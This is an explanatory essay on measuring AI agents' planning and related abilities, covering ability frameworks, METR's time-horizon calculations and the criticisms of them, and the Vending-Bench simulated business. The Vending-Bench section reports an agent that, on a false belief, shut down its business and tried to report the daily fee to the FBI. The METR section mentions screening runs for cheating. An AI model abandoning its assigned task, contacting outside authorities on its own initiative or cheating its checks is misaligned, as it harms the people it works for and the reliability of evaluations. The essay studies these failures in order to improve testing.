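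The framework by Burnell and colleagues does not treat agency as a separate faculty. It puts tool use under generation, where it means only carrying out an action well. Deciding on the action belongs to executive functions, which include planning, keeping to a goal and holding back a habitual response. Noticing a mistake belongs to metacognition, a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. If an agent books the wrong flight, the fault could lie in any of these. Tests for some of them are also scarce. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announced the framework, lists executive functions, metacognition, learning, attention and social cognition as the abilities with the largest evaluation gap.

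Each OECD scale has five levels, with full human equivalence at the top, and experts rate current AI after reviewing benchmark results. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the best ratings on different scales can belong to different systems. Among systems released up to the end of 2024, large language models led on language, AlphaZero (a program that plays board games) led on creativity, and older rule-based programs beat language models on problem solving, at level 2 against level 1. Combining the best rating from every scale therefore describes a system that nobody has built. This is a serious drawback for a list about agents, because a single agent has to use all its abilities on the same task.

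AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of the report, counts eight limitations but has six headings. Most of these aren't abilities in a psychologist's sense. Long tasks and complex environments are kinds of work that systems do worse on, while reliability concerns how often they go wrong. Such headings suit a list of limitations, and most of them describe problems that particularly affect agents, since small errors add up over many steps. But AISI mostly interviewed experts who think that scaling up language models will be enough to reach AGI, so researchers who disagree might add other barriers.

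Shevlane and colleagues' list has the clearest entry on agency, long-horizon planning, which they define as making plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them to obstacles and adversaries, and doing so in new settings without much trial and error. They leave out generally useful abilities, such as browsing the internet, and the harm a model could do by performing an important job badly. These omissions make sense for a list of hazards but would leave large gaps in a general list.

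### Ability, length, occupation or hazard

Listing results by ability helps most when a reader cares about a task that nobody has tested. If most tasks draw on a few dozen abilities, a reader who knows a system's level on each can reason about new tasks. Ability labels also help to explain failures. When an agent plans well but keeps paying invoices it should have queried, its developer knows which ability to examine. But the labels can be wrong. The ADeLe Team (Zhou and colleagues) compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the items required. Nine scored 0% for validity, and the best scored 40%.

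Task length is a single number in a familiar unit. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Almost anyone can understand a rise from one hour to ten. The measure requires no theory of the mind, and it doesn't saturate as long as someone can build longer tasks. The ADeLe Team calls it simplistic but reports that its own estimate of human working time was very predictive. The team objects that one dimension predicts and explains less than several do. For example, translating a contract and negotiating one may both take a person three hours, but an agent could be much better at one than the other.

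A list organised by occupation starts from jobs, as employers considering agents usually do, and it exposes work for which no benchmark exists. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay based on discussions with people from AI companies, universities and business, argues that tests cover what is easy to measure and that nobody in AI has characterised what people actually do. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates individual job tasks on four levels for the agents publicly available in October 2026. From lowest to highest, the agent has no meaningful role, assists a person step by step, completes substantial parts but leaves something essential for a person to do or correct, or finishes the task.

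The index also records what keeps a task below the top level: physical presence, legal accountability, personal trust, or access to systems and data. A table of abilities would miss several of these limits, because an agent can draft a contract without errors and still need a person to sign it. But including them makes the ratings harder to use as evidence about AI, since a change in the law could raise a rating without any change in the agents.

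A hazard list is for people who must decide whether to release or restrict a model. It highlights rare but disastrous abilities that an average would obscure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* takes this approach, covering domains critical to national security and public safety. Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if it were capable of causing extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals. They expect the riskiest cases to combine several abilities and note that a user or a hired worker could supply a missing one. Readers who consider each ability on its own can therefore underestimate the danger.

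One test result can carry all four kinds of label, so a suite doesn't have to choose among them. However, organising by ability also involves the empirical claim that ability levels predict success on new tasks.

### What ability profiles predict

Zhou and colleagues tested this claim on 15 language models and 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, in work later published in *Nature*. They wrote a rubric for each of 18 scales, running from 0 (the item doesn't require the ability) to 5 and above. GPT-4o then rated every item on every scale. Its ratings on a sample had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

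They ran each model on the items and plotted its success rate against the level of demand on one scale, leaving out items that demanded more of anything else. To this they fitted a falling S-shaped curve, in simplified form

$$P(\text{success} \mid d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d-a)}},$$

where $d$ is the demand, $k$ is the steepness and $a$ is the model's *ability*, the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. On knowledge of natural science, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and an average score of 62%. Repeating the level-5 items 500 times would push the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. An ability in this sense describes the model, whereas an average score also depends on which items the tester happened to choose.

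To predict individual results, they trained a separate statistical predictor for each language model, using each item's 18 demand ratings and an estimate of how hard the item was to guess. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

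| What the predictor had to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from tasks it had trained on | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Items from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Items from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks and it did much worse on unseen benchmarks. So the ratings contain information that carries over to new questions. The evidence for ability profiles is less direct, because the predictor learns from thousands of the model's past results rather than from the 18 ability numbers. A reader can also compare a profile with a task's demands by eye, but Zhou and colleagues consider the trained predictor better.

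The evidence is even weaker for agents. The items are all text, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve dynamic interaction or adaptive decisions. The models date from early 2025 or before. On unseen benchmarks, the predictions worsened mainly for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Of the models in the study, these are the most similar to the ones inside today's agents.

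*PACE* (2026) argues that cheap, non-agentic tests should in principle predict agentic results too, because they measure many of the same abilities. SWE-bench, for example, requires planning, code generation and verification, which non-agentic tests also measure. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and Fried (2026) predict an agent's success on coding tasks it has not attempted. They use features that language models extract from the problem statement, code, tests and reference solution, and represent each agent by its model and harness. This is encouraging, but the features go well beyond ratings of ability, and Ge and colleagues conclude that the environment and grading set-up substantially affect measured performance. The data behind *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) now allow a wider test, covering 5,230 tasks from 17 agentic benchmarks and 497 combinations of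 model and harness. However, they average only 1.2 attempts per agent and task, so the individual results are noisy.

### When strong abilities fail together

An agent can score well on each ability separately and still fail a task that needs them all. One reason is that small failure rates compound. If a task requires six abilities, each is good enough 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the agent succeeds about 74% of the time ($0.95^6 \approx 0.74$). A reader could calculate that loss from the separate scores. The agent can also fail to use the result of one ability to guide another, and this additional loss appears only when a task combines them. For example, an agent might find the right fare rule, remember it and know how to use the booking tool, but not apply the rule when it books.

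Testers can estimate that loss if a suite contains both simple and compound tasks. In *GroundAct* (2025), an agent told to clean a table must realise that it has no cleaning action and fetch a tool. To clean the heaviest table, it must also compare weights and plan several steps. If an agent passed 90% of the comparison tasks and 90% of the tool tasks, and its failures were independent, it would pass about 81% of tasks that combine the two. If it passed only 60%, the 21-point gap would be the loss from having to link the two abilities, provided that each part was no harder in combination than alone.

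Judging from failed runs, ability names seem useful but not sufficient. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes an analysis in which Ritchie and colleagues tested twelve models on 150 tasks. The failures clustered at five levels: calling tools correctly, planning, adapting to surprises, staying consistent with the facts, and drawing inferences. Random failures wouldn't cluster like this, so the names help with diagnosis. But one failure can fit several names. In an example from *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which uses similar levels, an agent doesn't know that its tool is no longer at its workstation. It may have a sound plan and know how to use the tool, but fail because it never checks that the tool is there. An observer could call that poor adaptation, poor information gathering or a plan that lacked a check.

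Fixing one weakness may leave most failures in place. In Shi and colleagues' banking test, agents still failed most tasks even when they didn't have to search for the bank's documents. Burnell and colleagues accept that cognitive tests can't replace tests of the actual workflow, and say researchers still have to show how a weakness in one faculty affects practical work.

### A row or an attribute?

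The reason to give agency its own row is that carrying out a long plan may be a skill that transfers between subjects. An agent could know a lot about chemistry, law and software but be unable to finish a long project in any of them, and subject rows alone wouldn't reveal the common cause. The row matters even more in a hazard list, because planning can enable an agent that knows how to attack a computer network to carry out the attack.

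Agency involves several abilities, and an agent can keep to its goal for hours yet handle people badly. A single score would average the two. It would also credit the model with work done by the harness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives two examples. If a monitor tracks the background state, the model doesn't have to keep track of things it can't currently see, and if the tools are well specified, it doesn't have to work out which actions are possible. The paper's ability profiles therefore describe models in isolation rather than deployed agents. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, though they admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness.

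*AgentOmnia* (2026) treats abilities as labels on tasks, and a task can have several. A procurement request may require understanding, information gathering, planning, tool use and keeping track of state. This is better than giving agency a single row in the list. Planning should keep its own row because it can fail separately from the other abilities. Every row should also say whether its evidence is agentic, meaning that it comes from runs in which the system had to act rather than from single answers. The two kinds of evidence can give different results for the same ability. A model might estimate its confidence accurately in a quiz, yet pay a deposit without checking a price it was unsure about.

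A suite should report task length alongside each ability, though this is more contentious. Zhou and colleagues call volume, their scale for human working time, "extraneous". They argue that ten easy additions in one item are harder to get entirely right than one, but don't require more skill at arithmetic. This is reasonable in a test of arithmetic, but staying accurate through the hundredth step is much of what a user wants from an agent. AISI also lists long tasks as a limitation in their own right. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) reports complexity in a similar way, calculating an agent's success rate separately at each level.

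### Rating "organise a conference"

Suppose an agent has to organise a two-day conference for 150 people, with eight months to prepare and a fixed budget. It has email, a web browser, a calendar, a spreadsheet and a payment account. The ratings below are illustrative and follow the form of Zhou and colleagues' scales. A 0 means the task doesn't need the ability, and a 5 means the demand would stretch an experienced organiser.

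| Ability | Demand | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 | Venue, speakers, catering and registration depend on one another, and some bookings are hard to reverse |
| Tool use | 2 | The tools are ordinary and well documented, though a wrong payment is costly |
| Acting under uncertainty | 4 | The agent must commit money before it knows attendance or has every reply |
| Memory | 4 | Hundreds of details accumulate over eight months, and later messages overrule earlier ones |
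| Self-monitoring | 3 | The agent must notice double bookings and stalled conversations, but other people will catch some errors |
| Dealing with people | 4 | Speakers need persuading, the venue will negotiate and the hosts may disagree |

Second Thoughts finds much the same mixture in planning a child's summer, which requires tracking hundreds of constraints, choosing what to ask each family member, and judging when to follow up and when an assumption is safe.

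The ratings depend on the set-up. A project database that recorded every decision and issued reminders might reduce the demand on memory from 4 to 2. If the hosts had already booked the venue and speakers, the demands on planning and handling uncertainty would fall too. To diagnose a failure, testers can change one condition at a time and see which change lets the agent finish.

Suppose the agent has an ability of 4 in all six rows. By Zhou and colleagues' definition, it has a 50% chance of success on items that demand level 4 of one ability and no more than level 4 of the others. There is no established way to combine six such numbers into the odds of a successful conference. The agent might also fail to use the result of one ability when exercising another. For example, it plans to pay a non-refundable venue deposit on Thursday. On Wednesday the main speaker writes that she can come only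 a week later. The agent reads the message, records the new date and replies politely, but on Thursday it pays the deposit for the old date. Each step looks competent, but the agent never used the email to revise the payment.

Even an agent that made no such mistake might need a person to sign the venue contract. *The Delegation Divide* would then put the task at its second-highest level because of the accountability barrier, whatever the agent's abilities.

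### A minimum set

Researchers haven't yet established statistically how many abilities a list needs. The ADeLe Team cites analyses of language models' scores that found one, two or three underlying abilities, and attributes the disagreement to changing sets of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. These analyses rely on differences between models, so they can't detect an ability that every model has or that every model lacks. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted results about as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team concludes that the initial choice of abilities matters less than checking which of them predict results for a given model and set of tasks. A short list is therefore a reasonable start, provided its editors merge or drop rows that don't help predict results.

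For agentic tasks, it seems sensible to name an ability only if a system can fail a task for lack of it when its other abilities are adequate, and if testers can vary how much a task requires it without changing the demand for the others. The six abilities in the conference example meet both conditions, though the frameworks don't support all six equally.

| Ability | Support | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
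| Planning and keeping to a goal | Burnell and colleagues, under executive functions; Shevlane and colleagues; AISI, under long tasks | The OECD and Zhou and colleagues have no separate scale |
| Tool use | Burnell and colleagues, under generation; Ritchie and colleagues' lowest level | The harness may do much of the work |
| Acting under uncertainty | Zhou and colleagues, under relevant information and calibration; AISI, under complex environments | None of the five frameworks uses this name, and it overlaps with self-monitoring |
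| Memory, including learning during the task | Burnell and colleagues, as two faculties; OECD; AISI, under adaptability | Zhou and colleagues doubt that working memory is a useful concept for AI |
| Self-monitoring | Burnell and colleagues, OECD and Zhou and colleagues, all under metacognition; AISI, under reliability | Little about its importance, but good tests are scarce |
| Dealing with people | Burnell and colleagues; OECD; Zhou and colleagues, under mind modelling | Shevlane and colleagues list persuasion and deception as dangers |

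Uncertainty and self-monitoring are the two abilities most likely to be merged. They are worth listing separately because uncertainty concerns gaps in what the agent knows about the world, while self-monitoring concerns the agent's own mistakes. An agent may notice that a caterer's quote omits tax and ask about it, but never notice that it has entered the same invoice twice.

The dispute about memory is partly about whether it matters how a system remembers. Burnell and colleagues include working memory under executive functions, but they deliberately score what a system achieves, not how it does so. By that standard, an agent that looks up the right detail in its own notes has remembered it. There is broad support for listing the ability to deal with people, but the evidence is limited, since Zhou and colleagues had only about 300 items for estimating mind modelling.

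The set needs a seventh row for whole tasks that rely heavily on several of the six abilities at once, because otherwise it would miss failures that arise when an agent has to combine them. Reliability doesn't need its own row, since testers can measure it in every row by repeating the runs. Reasoning and subject knowledge matter to agents too, but ordinary tests already cover them. Vision and physical manipulation matter only in some environments. Original insight is the most debatable omission, because most of the experts AISI interviewed considered its absence a major shortcoming. The conference doesn't require much of it, but a list that covered agents doing scientific research would have to include it.

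## How should long-horizon planning be measured?

Researchers usually test planning on "long-horizon" tasks. A task can be called long-horizon because it would take a person a long time, it needs many steps, each step depends on earlier ones, or the agent has to keep track of a goal for months. Organising a conference is long in all four senses. Many tasks are long in only one or two, and an agent can handle one kind of length but not another.

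| Task | Human working time | Steps | Dependence between steps | Keeping the goal in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems | 1,000 hours | Thousands | None between problems | Easy, since each problem restates it |
| Debug a program in which every fix exposes another fault | Days | Hundreds | Deep | Moderate |
| Restack a pile of blocks in a given order | Minutes | Dozens | Deep | Easy |
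| Watch an inbox for six months and forward one supplier's notice | Minutes | Few | Shallow | Hard |

Testers can count the steps in a run's log, but the count depends on the harness. An agent that can write a script renames 500 files in one step, while one that has to click through a file manager needs at least 500. Depth, the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before, is a better measure of the planning involved. Mia Li's flight booking has a depth of about three: find the flights, work out how to split the price between certificate and card, and book. Looking at forty more flights would add steps without making the chain longer.

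Testers can check whether an agent keeps track of its goal by stating a requirement at the start, such as a spending limit, that matters only near the end. They can vary the amount of unrelated work in between.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Of the four, human working time has the best-known measure, METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that software can check. METR first measures how long the tasks take people, hiring professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible.

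The length of a task, $t$, is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If three people take two, four and eight hours, the length is $(2 \times 4 \times 8)^{1/3} = 4$ hours. If a fourth person gives up after ten hours, that attempt is excluded. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

METR then puts the model in a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Each run has limits on time and the amount of text. Software and staff check the runs for cheating, and several reviewers examine the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

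The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

$$P(\text{success} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the logarithms are base 2, each doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the formula gives one half.

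Suppose the fit gives $h = 240$ minutes and $\beta = 0.6$. The 80% horizon is the task length $t$ at which the formula equals 0.8. This requires $\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t) = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. The 80% horizon is thus 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours, or $240 / 2^{2.31} \approx 48$ minutes.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
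| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about 70 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could determine the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart with a 50% success threshold doesn't address reliability at all. That is a fair warning to anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR finds very similar growth at 50% and 80%. Nobody has measured whether the pattern holds at 99%.

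The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again therefore helps with only some of the tasks it fails.

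METR estimates the *doubling time* by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against model release date. The estimate depends a good deal on the starting year and the tasks. When METR (2026) moved in January to a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170, the estimates were as follows.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year at the new rate |
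|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not re-test the models from before 2023, so the top row of the new series uses their old values. Most of the change since 2023 came from the tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, though it considers the new suite better overall. It is clearly more certain that the rise is steep than that it is seventeenfold a year.

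### How errors build up

Small failure rates compound over the steps of a task, as they do over the abilities it needs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 0.90. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to half.

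Multiplying in this way assumes that each step depends on the ones before it and that the agent never fixes a mistake. In a batch of 1,000 separate maths problems, a mistake affects only one problem. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 1% error rate is effectively 0.1%. Some improvements on long tasks that look like better planning may therefore come from better checking.

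The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of this kind for METR's data, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The probability of finishing then decays like a radioactive substance with half-life $h$:

$$P(\text{success} \mid t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Ord's model is easy to test because it predicts the same ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons for every agent. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon should be $t = h \cdot \ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32\,h$, or about a third as long. METR's formula instead lets the ratio vary with $\beta$.

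Claude Opus 4.5's results don't fit Ord's model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Other AI systems also have shorter 80% horizons than the model predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | METR's 80% horizon |
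|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 4 min | About 75 s | 37 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, estimate of February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 to 4 h |

The last entry is a range because accounts of METR's chart differ. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours, and other reports give just over 3.

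These misses don't count as four independent refutations, because the models attempted many of the same tasks and the estimates are noisy. They probably occur because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent, as GPT-5's results already suggest. If failures arrive at a constant rate within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, average success falls to 80% at about 40 minutes and 50% at about three hours. The ratio is then 0.22 instead of 0.32, and a wider spread between tasks would lower it further. The data are therefore consistent with compounding errors within a task, but they rule out using one failure rate to predict an agent's success across the whole suite.

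The 80% figures may also be fragile because METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AIs hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. If an agent succeeds on about 80% of tasks in that range, a tiny change in ability could move its 80% horizon from 5 minutes to 25. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, is in that range. Fithian also concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

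### The ceiling and the November 2026 update

To find where success falls to 50%, testers need tasks on both sides of that point, but the best models fail few of the existing tasks. The values below are from the suite METR used until November 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
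| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | Outside the suite's reliable range |

The rows down to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, before METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had raised recent models' values by up to about a fifth. The Opus 4.6 figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's page in April. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration early in the year could be a statistical artefact, since the interval for Opus 4.6 stretches from below the previous leader's estimate to ten times above it. METR added Mythos Preview in May with a notice that its suite couldn't reliably measure anything above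 16 hours.

The small number of long tasks mattered more than the change in testing software. METR ran five models on the original tasks in both its old and new software, and every difference was well inside the uncertainty intervals. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, for example, went from 122 minutes to 164. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. Experts estimated the lengths of the other 26, so the longest horizons depend heavily on their estimates.

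On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models' performance on work relevant to AI research and development. The full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Newsroom America gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but METR's figure in March 2025 was about seven. Four months is close to the later estimate for models released since 2023.

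The open-ended tasks in the update test judgment. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers score. In another, it scores philosophical arguments. Models did worse than people at scoring arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

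Those two findings may explain why some press accounts called the designs borderline useful and others called them useless. The findings are compatible if the bar marks a minimum standard and METR would only want an evaluation that is a good deal better than that. In that case, the models improved noticeably in a year but still produced nothing METR's staff would use. A public list should report both findings, since either alone would be misleading.

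Designing an evaluation is closer to planning in the ordinary sense than most of METR's coding tasks are, because the designer has to decide what is worth finding out and foresee how a test could go wrong. It is also harder to train models to do. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a practice task. This works best when software can check success immediately, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Progress on checkable tasks therefore may not carry over to tasks like evaluation design, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

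### Disputes over the tasks and the people

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is the most thorough criticism of the time horizon in the press. Witkin thinks the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers. His argument concerns the original suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take people under a minute, seven are research tasks that take eight hours or more, and the other 97 come from a collection called HCAST, which supplies nearly every data point between those lengths.

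Witkin's complaint about realism starts from METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. Software scores every task, no other agents take part, and the environment usually doesn't change until the agent acts. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or penalize a single mistake. METR scored its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors based on such differences. No model in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, which Witkin argues should have been the headline result.

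It would have made a poor headline, because messy tasks probably tend to be longer and the models dated from early 2025 and had horizons of an hour or less. But as a criticism of using the chart to measure planning, the list is stronger than Witkin makes it. Planning is difficult mostly because of scarce resources, irreversible mistakes, other people and a changing world. A suite that largely leaves these out measures sustained technical work, which requires some planning but not the kind the conference organiser needs.

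METR concedes much of this in its FAQ, though it doesn't name Witkin. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that agents did worse on messier ones, and that performance dropped substantially when it judged agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It denies that an eight-hour horizon means AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Its timings are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who knew the code would often be faster. The gap between test results and real work also appears within companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

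Witkin also suspects that models had already seen some of the answers. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 task families in METR's suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR keeps its private tasks away from any provider that retains data, but models could still have seen solutions that were already online. If memorization helped, it would have raised scores on only some tasks, so applying the same discount to every score wouldn't correct for it.

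Witkin's most serious objection is to the human timings. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, and its 286 successful attempts covered 97 tasks, about three per task. It paid people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Witkin calls this sampling unscientific.

Bonuses that Witkin himself describes make the pay scheme less perverse than it sounds. People who succeeded at a task received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on it, and the bonus for being fastest was the full rate multiplied by that average. For someone paid $80 an hour on a task that averages five hours, deliberately taking an extra hour earns about $80 but risks a $400 bonus. A person with a real chance of being fastest should therefore hurry. Someone who doesn't expect to be fastest has more reason to take their time, so the scheme could still have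 lengthened some timings.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, examines how much such errors matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Allow for chance variation in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |
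| Take account of people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher |

Having only three people per task therefore does limited harm, presumably because chance errors on different tasks partly cancel out. Bias is a bigger problem. If the people METR recruited were all unusually quick or slow, a four-hour horizon could really be anything from under two hours to more than nine. Witkin's pay argument implies that the published horizons are too long. Leaving out failed attempts shortens them, though, because the people who gave up would mostly have needed longer than those who finished.

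The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because, under the formula, if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well, so the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's stays the same. Only an error that changes with the length of the task would alter the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which can't be checked with METR's public data. Their times would then be shorter than an ordinary professional's, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. METR's trend is more reliable than any single horizon, and both are reliable mainly for technical tasks that software can check.

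### Running a simulated business

A simulated business can include much of what METR's tasks leave out. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in February 2025, an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email, waits for deliveries, fills the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and sales vary with price, season and day of the week. The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold goods.

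Each of these jobs is easy and quick, but doing them for months is difficult. A run can use more than 20 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far more than the models could take in at once, so the agent has to keep notes and look things up. By the measures in the table at the start of this section, the test requires many steps and requires the agent to keep its goal in view for a long time. Its chains of dependence are fairly short, because most orders depend little on those placed two months earlier.

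Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average in the original tests, about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task made $844. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that went wrong, often after the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one, the agent assumed that goods had arrived, failed to stock them, decided to close the business and stopped trying to sell anything, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Andon Labs found no clear link between such collapses and when the model's input filled up, so lack of room for the record doesn't seem to be the whole cause.

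The models in those tests are now nearly two years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but testers can still learn from the design. An average in dollars doesn't distinguish an agent that trades modestly all year from one that makes a large profit by April and then loses track of its goal. For a business owner, that difference matters more than the average. Testers should also record the worst run and the last day on which the agent did anything useful towards its goal. That day is a more direct measure than money of how well the agent keeps its goal in view.

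The money an agent earns also depends on skills other than planning. A model that haggles well or guesses the right price on the first day can earn more than a better planner. One remedy is to give some agents a fixed supplier and a fixed price list, so that only ordering and restocking remain, and compare their results with those from the full simulation.

### Changing one kind of length at a time

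The same approach works for any long task. Suppose an agent completes 30% of its attempts to organise the eight-month conference. The testers could stop it at month four, replace its work with a correct set of bookings and records, and let it continue. If it completes 70% of the first halves and 70% of these prepared second halves, and its failures in the two are independent, it should complete about 49% of full runs. The 19-point gap comes from something carried over from the first half, such as a wrong date in the notes or a goal the agent has lost track of.

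To separate those two causes, the testers could keep the agent's own records but restate the goals at month four. If that brings success close to 49%, the agent had lost track of its goals. If it makes no difference, mistakes in the records are the more likely cause. To test whether dependence between decisions causes trouble, they could compare the agent's results on the conference with its results on eight months of unrelated bookings that take a person equally long. An agent that does well on the bookings and badly on the conference can keep working over a long period but has trouble when one decision constrains the next.

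These comparisons take several times as many runs as a single score, because each condition needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from luck. With 50 runs per condition, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so even a 19-point gap between conditions would be barely detectable. Testers who can run only one extra condition should probably choose the restart from correct records, since it shows whether the length of the task is causing the failures.

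## How should tool use be measured?

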